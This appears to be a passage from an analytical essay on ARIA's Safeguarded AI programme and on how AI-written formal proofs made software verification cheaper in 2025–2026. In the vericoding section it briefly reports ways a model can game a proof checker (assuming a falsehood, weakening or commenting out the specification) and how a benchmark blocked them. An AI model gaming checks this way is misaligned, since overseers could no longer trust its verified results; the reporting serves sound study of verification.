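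Answering the commenter's question would therefore require a list of actual fields, with an estimate of *m* for each. The only way to get reliable estimates is to enter a few of those fields and track the costs.

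## Safeguarded AI: a public programme that tested the idea, 2024 to 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research with public money, planned to enter several fields at once. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. David Dalrymple, who designed it, wanted at least one organisation to deploy a guaranteed-safe AI system and keep it running. ARIA dropped that plan before any team had a product to sell. It now pays for proofs that ordinary software is secure.

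### Three objections

Dalrymple organised the programme around three objections to guaranteed-safe AI and gave each one to a different group of teams.

The first objection was that nobody can specify formally what safety means in the real world. One group was to answer it by building software that would let experts on power grids or epidemics write world models and safety specifications without special training in mathematics. Models from different fields also had to fit together. For example, a lockdown changes the demand for electricity, so a planner should be able to connect an epidemic model to a grid model. If this worked, each new field would cost less to enter.

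The second was that training an AI system to meet such a specification would never be economically competitive. A machine-learning group was to train a controller with proven safety limits and show in simulation that it performed better and handled faults better than controllers without a proof.

The third was the objection from the first section that "no one would really use them". The applications group would answer it with a real deployment.

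In the full design, general-purpose models would do most of the work. Some would draft the world model from scientific papers and data, while people audited every change. Another would search for a proof, and the developer would keep training the controller until the proof succeeded. A customer such as a grid operator would receive only the proven controller and would never use the powerful models behind it.

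ARIA divided the work on tools among many groups. It lists 22 theory projects, run by universities, small companies and independent researchers, which together were to produce one dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages. It also paid six teams of social scientists, lawyers and philosophers to study how the technical work should reflect public values. But it planned to give the machine-learning money to a single non-profit organisation. ARIA (2025) offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to write proposals, and planned to give the winner £18 million for work from the beginning of 2026 to the end of the programme.

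Ownership rules would have limited what could move between fields. The tools would be open source, but the application teams would own their world models and controllers. The machine-learning group would keep most of its inventions secret because they could also make AI easier to misuse. A water company could have used the grid team's modelling software for free, but it would have had to buy the grid team's model of a pump or build its own.

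### What made a good first market

Dalrymple originally planned to choose the application teams last. After comments from outside experts, he moved that step up to second so that customers' needs could shape the tools. He also published seven criteria for a suitable field.

Two of them would let a team measure its progress. The problem had to come in many sizes, from nearly trivial to far beyond current methods. For a power grid, these might range from one building and its battery, through a town, to a whole country. The field also needed an existing controller or forecasting method to compare with, since an operator has little use for a guarantee on a system that performs worse than the old one.

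Two more requirements, settled science and predictable behaviour, ruled out fields where the world model would be too hard to write, though his list of candidates still included weather prediction. A fifth requirement was either unbiased data or a plan for dealing with the bias.

The last two were the commercial ones from the first section: a field where AI is too unreliable to be used, and a benefit of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Dalrymple wanted a convincing demonstration by the end of the programme in at least one narrow field where full deployment would have a net present value of billions of pounds. The two figures are consistent. At the 5.33% discount rate he uses elsewhere, £200 million a year for ever is worth about £3.8 billion today.

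These criteria suit a research project, but a company would start with different ones. The research criteria don't require a customer who has named a price for a guarantee, a regulator who has agreed to accept one, or an estimate of how much of the world model another field could reuse. And a benefit of £200 million a year may be spread over millions of electricity bills, so that no single buyer has that much to spend.

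### Why rivals might hold back

Dalrymple's greatest hope did not depend on winning customers one at a time. He imagined two players, either companies or countries, each deciding how to use powerful AI. Each could hold back, using it only under safety guarantees until the dangerous period was over, or race ahead with ordinary AI.

In his model, winning the race with ordinary AI is worth 1 if there is no catastrophe, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a rival's ordinary AI is worth 0.10. Winning with guaranteed AI is worth α, and the loser gets at least 99% as much, because he assumes that the winner would share the benefits. The value of α depends on how long the restriction lasts:

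α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

*T* is the length of the restriction in years, and α₀ is the share of ordinary AI's value that guaranteed systems produce during those years. The discount factor γ is 1/1.0533, based on the American central bank's interest rate at the time, so a pound next year is worth about 95 pence now. γᵀ is the share of all future value that arrives after the restriction ends. For ten years it is about 0.595, so even a player who earned nothing for a decade would keep almost 60% of the total. In the published case, guaranteed systems produce 16.9% of ordinary AI's value during the restriction, which adds 0.068 and brings α to about 0.66.

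Dalrymple also assumes that ordinary AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and guaranteed AI a 0.6% chance, and that a player who holds back alone wins only 5% of the time. The table shows what the first player can expect.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First player holds back | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| First player races | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The 0.51 is the payoff from breaking an agreement. A player who races against a restrained rival wins 95% of the time, but half of those wins end in catastrophe, which leaves 0.475. The restrained rival wins the other 5% of the time and shares, which adds about 0.03. Since 0.51 is less than 0.66, neither player gains by breaking the agreement.

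The published case covers only one combination of *T* and α₀, but the same assumptions give a general condition. Holding back together is worth 0.989α to each player, after allowing for the small risk of catastrophe and the loser's slightly smaller share. Breaking the agreement is worth 0.475 + 0.049α. The agreement is therefore stable if

0.989α ≥ 0.475 + 0.049α

which means that α must be at least 0.505. For any other risk of catastrophe *p* from ordinary AI, the threshold is about 1.01 × (1 − *p*).

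The next table gives the smallest α₀ that keeps the agreement stable. These are calculations from ARIA's assumptions, not figures that ARIA published.

| Length of restriction | α₀ needed if ordinary AI's risk is 50% | α₀ needed if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0 | 53% |
| 13 years | 0 | 61% |
| 15 years | 9% | 65% |
| 20 years | 23% | 70% |
| 30 years | 37% | 76% |

If the risk is 50%, guaranteed systems don't need to earn anything as long as the restriction lasts less than about 13 years. The thesis's conditions are more than 5% of ordinary AI's value and a restriction of less than 15 years. These are about right, since 5% is enough for a 14-year restriction.

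Dalrymple thought people currently expected the research to take 30 years and to yield 3% of ordinary AI's value along the way. He hoped a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%. In the model, nearly all the improvement comes from the shorter wait, because at 13 years the agreement would hold even if the research yielded no value along the way.

The amounts are also far larger than one niche market. If ordinary AI were worth £1 trillion a year, 9% of that would be £90 billion, or 450 markets worth £200 million each. A single demonstration could at most persuade people that hundreds more would follow.

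The results depend heavily on the 50% risk. Dalrymple chose that figure with a mathematical rule for expressing as little confidence as possible about whether a catastrophe will happen, and didn't estimate it from evidence. If the players think the risk is 20%, guaranteed systems must produce more than half of ordinary AI's value for ten years, which no beachhead market could do. For a ten-year restriction, earnings of up to 16.9% change the outcome only if the players put the risk between about 34% and 41%. Above that range they would keep the agreement without any earnings, and below it 16.9% is too little. Real players would disagree about the risk, and the agreement fails if either of them thinks the risk is too low to justify it.

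The discount rate matters almost as much. Dalrymple also tried a rate of 1%, which makes a ten-year restriction cost so little that the agreement is stable even at a risk of 20% and with no earnings. Governments might use a rate that low, but companies that have to repay investors probably wouldn't.

Even in the published case, it is also stable for both players to race. If the rival races, the first player gets 0.28 by racing and only 0.08 by holding back. A player should hold back only if it thinks the rival is at least 57% likely to do the same. The risk from ordinary AI would have to exceed about 93% before it made sense to hold back while the rival raced. So the programme might have helped to sustain an agreement, but someone would still have had to negotiate it. By May 2026, Nora Ammann, who had taken over as director, judged that a timely international consensus had become less likely.

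### The application teams

Nine teams won places in the first round of applications, two of them led by Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Dalrymple meant this round to be broad and fairly cheap. The teams would work part-time, finding out what customers needed and drafting world models and specifications by hand, because the AI tools didn't exist yet. He expected to pick two to four full teams later to build products with those tools.

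ARIA has published the most about the supply-chain team, led by the chief executive and chief technology officer of the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA says the team then modelled these supply chains and checked where guaranteed-safe AI would be most useful. The team is working with industrial partners on systems meant to cut costs and deliver more drugs on time.

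The interviews are one part of the cost of entering a new field. If each took a day to arrange, hold and write up, 80 of them would take one person about four months. Four months' pay is a small part of the £5 million per field that the first section assumed, so most of the cost would have to come from building the model, checking it and keeping it current. A second drug company could probably reuse much of what the team learned, but a grid operator could probably reuse little beyond the interview method.

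ARIA doesn't appear to have published what any of these companies would pay for a guarantee, what the models cost to build, or a proven limit on a risk such as running out of a drug. Having industrial partners is encouraging, but companies often join publicly funded projects that cost them little. It would be much better evidence of demand if one of them kept paying after the grant ended.

### The pivot

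Applications for the £18 million machine-learning grant were due to close on 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple recalled telling two colleagues shortly before the deadline that he would probably reject every applicant. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked why they didn't stop, an option Dalrymple hadn't considered. The chief executive agreed during a call, and ARIA cancelled the grant.

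Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had found the same. He therefore expected that many of the skills the new organisation was supposed to develop would "come online soon by default". ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

The original plan was mainly about controllers for physical systems, but the new toolkit is also meant to cover software, chips and groups of AI agents. Ammann describes a database that lets many agents work on their own copies of a large model and can reject changes that lack a valid proof. She expects people to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions, because a proof checker can't check whether those are right.

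In 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second round of applications for physical systems. The nine existing teams could finish their projects, and ARIA said it might extend a few that had made exceptional progress.

| Part of the programme | Original plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Open-source software for models, specifications and proofs | Expanded with the £18 million |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit | Cancelled |
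| Applications, first round | Nine teams study customers' needs | Teams finish as planned |
| Applications, second round | Two to four teams build products for physical systems | Cancelled |
| Cybersecurity | None | £20 million call in May 2026 |

ARIA dropped the physical systems and the machine-learning grant for different reasons. The physical applications were supposed to demonstrate a safer way to supply powerful AI, in which customers received proven controllers instead of access to a general-purpose model. This made most sense if developers kept their most dangerous models away from the public. ARIA says rapid progress has since falsified the hypothesis that they might do so.

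This matters to the niche argument, although ARIA doesn't put it in those terms. If powerful AI were available only with a guarantee, a grid operator who wanted the AI would have to buy the guarantee too. Once anyone can use a powerful model without a guarantee, the guaranteed version has to compete with it on price and performance.

### From power grids to firewalls

Dalrymple's first idea for the new direction was a formally verified firewall. Operators of power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send commands along dedicated wires, but many now use the internet, where attackers can reach them. Such a firewall could protect the connection between two sites. He took encouragement from DARPA's HACMS programme, whose leader, Kathleen Fisher, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

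The same grid operator that might have bought a guaranteed controller could buy this firewall, but the firewall needs a model of how programs run on a processor and what messages can arrive, rather than a model of the grid. In the call for proposals, ARIA argues that these possibilities are bounded and that engineers can, in principle, describe all of them. The claim leaves out stolen passwords, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers and attacks on the physical hardware.

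Even with those exclusions, the modelling isn't finished. ARIA notes that manufacturers often describe a processor's behaviour only in prose manuals hundreds of pages long, and that ambiguities are discovered when two versions of the processor behave differently. Someone has to translate those manuals into mathematics before a proof about a program can cover the chip it runs on.

The call offered £20 million for three to six "blue teams" and one "red team". In each eight-week cycle, the blue teams have six weeks to build software and prove its main security properties. The red team, which can watch all of the work, then has a week to break the software. In the last week, the blue teams study the attacks and choose a harder target. The attacks can reveal gaps in the specification that the proof can't reveal.

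ARIA expected a blue team to have two to four people and a budget of £2.5 million to £3.5 million, including up to £200,000 of computing per cycle on average. Eight cycles fit between September 2026 and the end of November 2027, so a team that used its whole allowance would spend £1.6 million on computing, roughly half of its budget. By contrast, almost all of the cost of seL4 and CompCert was specialists' time.

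In the call, ARIA also values a robust defence at a trillion pounds a year or more. It bases this on estimates that cyberattacks cost several trillion pounds a year worldwide and that 30–40% of this comes from attacks on software alone. Even if both figures are right, they measure the harm that a complete solution would prevent, and a single verified component would prevent only a small part of it. Buyers may also leave others to pay, since a company that secures its own system protects its customers and suppliers for free. ARIA calls this a public good, which supports the case for government funding but makes it doubtful that private customers will pay.

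By October 2026 ARIA had chosen more projects than it planned, and it still reviews new applications every quarter. Eight teams share £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each, for work that ranges from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. If one team's component ended up on ten million phones, the proof would have cost about 28 pence per phone. A controller for the national grid would have far fewer copies over which to spread the cost.

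If the teams started on schedule, their first cycle ended in late October. ARIA doesn't seem to have published any proofs or red-team reports from it yet. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an article that makes ARIA's case for the call, asks whether the methods are ready for an effort on the scale of the Y2K fix. The contracts run for another year, and ARIA says the ultimate test will be whether infrastructure operators adopt the results.

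In most of this work, the AI system writes the proof and the guarantee covers ordinary software, so it isn't guaranteed-safe AI in the original sense. A verified barrier around an AI agent comes closer because it limits what the agent can reach, but the agent can still do harm through the actions it is allowed to take. Ammann still wants to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, and is considering another call for applications in 2027. The programme ends that December, so a new team would have at most a year.

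### Demand and timing

The pivot is weak evidence about demand. ARIA stopped before any grid operator or drug company had to choose between a guaranteed system and an ordinary one, so the objection that nobody would use guaranteed-safe AI is still unanswered. ARIA did not give a lack of customers as a reason for the pivot. It might have found the second round harder to cancel if operators had been ready to sign contracts, but nobody outside ARIA can tell whether this affected the decision. ARIA also paid for everything itself, so the programme never reached the stage at which niche customers' money was supposed to bring costs down.

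The evidence on timing is much stronger. The case for starting in a niche requires the cost gap to close before the rest of the economy adopts ordinary AI. Less than two years after publishing his plan, Dalrymple concluded that ordinary AI was advancing too fast for it. Oxford announced its projects in April 2025, and a working product was due by the end of 2027. If the cost of ordinary AI halves every year, as in the first section's example, it falls more than sixfold between those dates.

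A slower plan could not have fixed this, and it might not have been possible to go faster because grid operators need measurements from every season, approval from regulators and long trials alongside the existing system. Dalrymple said faster feedback was one reason for moving to information technology, where a team can release a component, see it fail and replace it within weeks.

The machine-learning grant suggests that companies building general-purpose models will pay to lower costs. ARIA cancelled it because those companies were about to supply the same skills, and they were spending far more than £18 million for reasons unrelated to power grids. Dalrymple hopes they will in turn use ARIA's open-source tools, and tasks such as verifying a firewall, to train their next models. The niche would then provide training exercises for general AI but hardly any revenue. Such exercises are useful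 because a proof checker passes a program only if it is correct in every case, whereas a model can sometimes cheat on a finite set of tests.

AI progress may overtake the new plan too. During the first cycle, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*). ARIA's teams can respond by choosing harder targets every eight weeks, which would have been much more difficult for a team halfway through a three-year model of the power grid.

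## AI-written proofs: how verification became cheaper in 2025 and 2026, and who paid

In about a year, language models progressed from proofs about short, self-contained functions to the proofs about 123 open-source libraries that Anthropic announced in October 2026. Most of the work in between used the same loop. A model receives a specification and writes a program, along with a proof that the program meets the specification. A proof checker accepts the proof or returns error messages, which the model uses to try again.

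### Why nobody has to trust the model

Suppose a model has to write a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. This solution is in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification:

```
method Sum(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures 2*s == n*(n+1)
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n && 2*s == i*(i+1)
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The "ensures" line is the specification, which requires twice the answer to equal *n*(*n* + 1). The "invariant" line is the model's contribution to the proof, a claim that should hold before and after every pass through the loop. Dafny checks that the claim holds at the start, when *i* and *s* are both 0, and that each pass preserves it. A pass adds *i* + 1 to *s*, so 2*s* becomes *i*(*i* + 1) + 2(*i* + 1), which equals (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2), as the claim requires for *i* + 1. When the loop stops, *i* equals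 *n*, so the claim is the same as the specification.

If the model had guessed 2*s* = *i*² instead, the claim would hold at the start but fail after one pass, when *i* and *s* are both 1. Dafny would reject it regardless of who or what proposed it. Finding invariants took 80% of the effort in the first step of the seL4 proof, so a model that can keep proposing them for Dafny to check is valuable.

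Dafny relies on an SMT solver, a large program that could contain mistakes. Lean and Rocq, two other proof languages, break every proof into elementary steps for a small kernel to check. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), says the kernel needs only a few thousand lines of code. Developers have also written independent versions of Lean's kernel (several are listed in Lean, 2026), so a cautious user can check a proof with more than one.

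Unless prevented, a model can still pass verification without proving that the code meets its specification. It can make Dafny assume something false, from which anything follows, or replace the specification with one that is always true. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, blocked both by scanning the model's answers and preventing it from changing the specification. They also guarded against answers that open a comment in one part of the file and close it in another, which would comment out the specification in between, but no model produced one.

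### From single functions to whole programs

Bursuc and colleagues use "vericoding" to mean generating a program and its proof from a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. After discarding the faulty ones and setting aside a large group of weaker Lean tasks, they tested nine models on most of the remaining tasks, allowing up to five attempts at each.

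| Language | Tasks | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 27% |

Most of these tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and some were easier than they should have been. When the team inspected a sample of successes by hand, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. But models improved quickly on an older set of 782 Dafny programs that lacked only their proofs, where the best model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later.

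By August 2026, researchers were testing agents on whole code repositories. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) adapted 43 repositories, with 2,705 specifications in total, and gave each agent 90 minutes per repository to write both the code and the proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories. The specifications it missed tended to depend on a few shared invariants that it never found. Both companies whose models were tested have since released stronger ones, so these results are slightly out of date.

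In five cases, an agent made the proof easier by replacing a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. The agents then proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they used the original algorithms. The simpler programs were correct but less efficient, so a customer could spend less on the proof and get slower software.

Mathematics also provides evidence that AI can speed up long machine-checked proofs. One mathematician working with an AI agent took three weeks to write a 25,000-line Lean proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become less frequent among larger numbers. An earlier machine-checked version had taken dozens of people more than a year, according to de Moura. But mathematicians had already stated the theorem precisely, while software owners often have no precise statement of what their programs should do.

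### A kernel in 102 days

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes the best-documented project on real software, which is also the easiest to compare with seL4. The project verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching and that was not designed with proof in mind. Xv6 runs on several processor cores at once and includes a file system, neither of which the original seL4 proof covered. The main theorem limits what can appear on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", for instance, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, even if the power fails and comes back.

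Claude Code wrote the proofs, while the two researchers designed the overall method and typed 6,058 prompts. The prompts had a median length of 13 words, and many only told Claude Code to finish a particular proof.

| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Proof per line of code | 23 lines | 240 lines |
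| Human effort | About 20 person-years | About 0.6 person-years at most |

The last figure assumes that both researchers worked on nothing else for 102 days. Unlike seL4's later proofs, the xv6 theorem doesn't show that one program can't spy on another. It also doesn't guarantee that the system ever responds. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are leading experts, so another team would probably need longer. Still, a thirtyfold reduction in human effort is far too large for these differences to explain.

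The computing is harder to price. The researchers spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions, plus rent for some cloud machines. But their agents read 174 billion tokens, nearly all of them repeated text that the provider had stored, and wrote 235 million. At assumed prices of $5 per million new tokens read, 50 cents per million repeated and $25 per million written, this would have cost about $104,000. If a person-year costs $300,000, labour adds about $168,000. The total is roughly $41 per line of code, compared with $362 for seL4, although the seL4 figure also includes writing the kernel.

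Proof repair also became faster. The team moved the proof to a new version of xv6 26 times, and the median update took 35 minutes of the agent's time and two prompts. The longest took 12 hours. On seL4, even a small local optimisation needed two or three days of proof repair. Most of the xv6 updates were small, so they don't show how long repair would take after a major new feature, but a proof that can be updated within a day could keep up with software that changes every week.

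### Proofs for software already in use

Other projects needed less supervision. Over about a week in early 2026, Claude converted the compression library zlib to Lean and wrote some 32,000 lines of proof, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026). The main theorem is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, as long as the original is smaller than a gigabyte. Claude chose the size limit because it made the proof easier, not because compression requires it, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it.

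Anthropic and Theorem worked at a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about compiled code, which remove the need to trust the compiler. The libraries they verified already had fuzz tests, which feed a program random data to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications and proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. The proofs average about 600,000 lines per compiled program, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации*, 2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

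As with Microsoft's SAGE, the specification, "don't crash", was easy to write, but a library that never crashes can still return wrong answers. The proofs also assume that programs do one thing at a time and rely on a simplified model of Linux.

### The models or the tools?

General-purpose models seem to have caused most of the fall in cost, since Lean and Rocq changed much less than the models did between 2024 and 2026. Claude had no special training in theorem proving when it converted zlib. Earlier researchers had built elaborate systems to steer proof search, but *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that general agents such as Claude Code and Codex did better without them.

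But the models depended heavily on existing tools to write and check their proofs. In the vericoding test, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 67.5% of the tasks in one language, Dafny, but only 10.7% of a similar set in another, Lean. Lean took more than twelve years to develop, and 750 people have contributed to its mathematical library. The xv6 proof used Iris, an existing framework for reasoning about concurrent programs, and an official model of the processor's instructions.

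Specialised users helped develop the tools that made verification cheaper, although few of them were the paying customers described in the niche argument. Mathematicians built Lean's library to check theorems. University researchers developed Iris, and public money funded much of the early work on Rocq, the language of the CompCert proof. Amazon now uses Lean for Cedar, and Microsoft uses it for a cryptographic library. Airlines and grid operators contributed little to developing these tools.

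With AI-written proofs, an early customer seems less likely to lock everyone into one design than the history of the light-water reactor suggested. After finishing the xv6 proof in Rocq, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to translate all of it into Lean. One of them made the switch, and the other barely noticed. The Lean version was half as long and took a fifth of the time to check.

### Investors and customers

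&Truth, a young company, raised $70 million in October 2026 from investors it did not name (Kim, 2026, *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*). The company says that AI speeds up verification at least a hundredfold and that its own methods add another factor of a hundred. It published no measurements to support the combined ten-thousandfold claim, and there is no public sign of customers yet.

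Sequent, a London start-up, raised only $2.2 million but already has a paying customer (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*). Its chief executive, Charles Cooper, leads Vyper, a language for writing programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. In 2021 he accidentally introduced a flaw into Vyper's compiler, and two years later attackers used it to take more than $60 million from the exchange Curve and other projects. Ramana Kumar, who had helped create the verified compiler CakeML, offered to prove Vyper's compiler correct, and the two later founded Sequent.

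Sequent's customer is Curve, which runs pools where depositors keep money for others to trade against. For one type of pool, Sequent has proved that no user can take more than a set amount from the depositors, whatever the user does and in whatever order. An AI system searches for the proof, and HOL4, a traditional checker, confirms it. Sequent will concentrate first on such blockchain programs, according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic backer Jaan Tallinn backs Sequent* (2026), which makes them its beachhead market.

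It is a sensible one. These programs are short, attackers can read them, and a single mistake can empty an account. If a proof would prevent a loss *L* that otherwise happens with probability *p*, it is worth buying when

*p* × *L* > cost of the proof

A proof that took 20 person-years and cost $6 million would be worthwhile against a potential loss of $60 million only if the chance of an attack were above 10%. At the xv6 project's estimated cost of $270,000, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. Many more companies face a risk that high, although their potential losses are usually smaller than Curve's.

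Neither company has disclosed its revenue. The investment reflects investors' expectations and may lower costs further, but it is not the customer spending that the niche argument relies on. Anthropic and OpenAI developed the models themselves for hundreds of millions of people with no interest in proofs, so that funding came from a third source.

### Saying what the software should do

As proofs get cheaper, writing the specification becomes a larger share of the total cost. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could be 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that appeared twice. A model can write and verify a program for either reading. Only the person who made the request knows which reading is right, so, as Lahiri points out, only they can confirm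 that a specification is correct.

Experts can also miss flaws in a specification. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required that everything in the answer appear in both lists and that nothing appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. Lahiri's automated method caught the problem by altering correct answers and checking whether the specification rejected the altered versions.

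Another remedy is to ask the user about examples. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds an input for which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they correctly judged as right or wrong rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short functions, and it isn't clear how many such questions a user would have to answer for a power grid.

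*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of security software written by AI agents, about which a verifier confirmed 49,280 separate claims. Even so, one encoder worked for only one of its possible settings, and a program that generated cryptographic keys passed every check with values in the wrong order. Nobody had specified the properties that would have ruled out these faults. The team needed ordinary tests, trials against other software, and human reviewers to catch such mistakes.

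Kaashoek and Zeldovich nearly missed a similar gap in the xv6 project. Their theorem assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk every time, so it proved nothing about saved files, yet towards the end of the project they believed it proved that files survive a power cut. An agent had recorded the gap among many other points in a long design document, which the researchers had not read in full. They found out when they asked whether all the work was finished.

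De Moura suggests saving effort on specifications by writing a slow program that is obviously correct and having AI prove that a fast one always gives the same result, much as chip makers compare two versions of a circuit. AI can also draft the specification. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports doing this for about 62 cents per program, whereas specifying and verifying one real parser by hand took five months, though the programs are not equally difficult. A specification drafted from existing code may also include the code's mistakes.

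### The assumptions underneath

A proof about software also depends on everything the software runs on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes describes having Claude attack the verified zlib over a weekend. In 105 million trials, Claude found no memory errors in the Lean code. It found one in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on, and a way to crash an unverified archive reader.

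The xv6 team also had to write a world model, though it only had to describe a computer. The processor model already existed, but the team needed about 3,000 more lines for the memory and devices. They ran 77 tests on the model and on three reference systems and found 35 differences, some of them harmless. One difference was that the model's disk always carried out requests in order, which a real disk may not do. The team corrected the model and then had to revise part of the proof.

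An engineer can reset a computer and rerun a test, but a grid operator can't repeat last January's cold spell to see whether a model predicts it correctly. There is also no manufacturer's manual for how millions of households use electricity. None of these projects reduced the cost of checking a model against the physical world. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) came closest to a physical system by having agents analyse a drone's autopilot. The agents found real bugs with almost no human labour, but a theorem about the autopilot's code doesn't establish how the aircraft behaves in a gust of wind.

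AI might also help write physical models, but a proof checker can't provide the strict feedback there that made AI proof-writing work. Dafny rejects an agent's wrong invariant within seconds, while a mistake in an equation for how batteries age may take years to show.

### Will verification go mainstream?

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream. For most software, he argued, proofs had cost more than the bugs they would prevent, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. He expected AI to make proofs cheaper. It would also increase the need for them, because people would rather check a short specification than review thousands of lines of AI-written code. He suspected that culture would soon be a bigger obstacle than technology (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*).

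Critics mostly objected to the claims about specifications. In *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, a Hacker News thread posted by evakhoury in 2025, one commenter argued that people don't know exactly what they want, so a verified application could still be full of bugs. They added that fewer people can read a formal specification than can write the code. Kleppmann had accepted that writing specifications takes expertise, but thought it far easier than writing proofs by hand.

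A year later, his forecast about cost looks right, but it is less clear whether verification has become mainstream. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an Anthropic engineer who had Claude describe a software kit in Lean and got 16 corrections from a few short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, welcome the result but point out that finding bugs this way doesn't establish that the remaining code is correct. Many programmers may adopt the tools without ever asking for a guarantee, as software companies did with the solvers they took from chip makers.

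Ordinary AI has also become cheaper. Anthropic's agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, or about 20 cents a line, without proving anything about it. At the token prices assumed above, the computing for the xv6 proof cost about $16 a line, nearly 80 times as much. The two projects are very different, and some of the xv6 work went into methods that others can reuse. Still, the comparison shows how proof can become much cheaper without making verified software cheaper relative to unverified software.

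By one estimate, verified software costs five times as much as good conventional engineering. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose AI cuts the cost of programming to a tenth and the cost of proof to a fiftieth, but only halves the cost of specifying the software and checking assumptions.

| Cost | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the program | 1 | 0.10 |
| Finding the proof | 3 | 0.06 |
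| Specification and assumptions | 1 | 0.50 |
| Total with a guarantee | 5 | 0.66 |
| Extra cost of the guarantee | 4 | 0.56 |
| Guaranteed cost ÷ ordinary cost | 5 | 6.6 |

The extra cost of the guarantee has fallen by 86% in pounds, but the guaranteed product now costs 6.6 times as much as the ordinary one, up from five times. A buyer with something valuable to protect will care about the extra cost in pounds. A buyer who just wants the cheapest acceptable product has even less reason to pay for the guarantee.

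Some researchers think this comparison leaves out the main benefit. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one person, working evenings and weekends, who used AI agents and a proof checker to design a chip in a matter of weeks. Its author concludes that verification makes such work faster, because without it a person would have to review everything the agents produce. If that is generally true, the table leaves out a large review cost for the ordinary product, and the guaranteed one could be cheaper. That would matter most for code that changes often. The xv6 theorem rests on about 4,600 lines of definitions, besides the processor model, so reading those definitions instead of the kernel would save a reviewer little on the first version and much more over the next 26.

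### Attackers as a source of demand

AI has also made unverified software more dangerous to own. Anthropic runs Project Glasswing to secure important software. In an update on the project, it estimated that its model Mythos Preview had found 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of them and confirmed that about 90% were real flaws, though not all were as serious as the model had rated them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities of all kinds to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Maintainers can't keep up, as Help Net Security also reported.

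This strengthens the case for proof, because a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, including those that nobody has found yet. It could also bring in customers who never considered formal verification before. Cooper argues that banks and governments have long protected old software by keeping the code secret, and that AI-assisted attackers are making secrecy less useful. Cooper sells the alternative, and Anthropic sells models that can both find flaws and prove their absence, so both have a commercial interest in the argument. But the number of confirmed flaws suggests that the threat is real.

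Who will pay is less clear. libexpat, one of the 123 libraries, reads XML for many other programs, so each user can wait for someone else to buy the proof. Curve could justify the expense because it had depositors to protect. Most open-source maintainers give their software away, so for now their proofs depend on AI companies and public funders such as ARIA.
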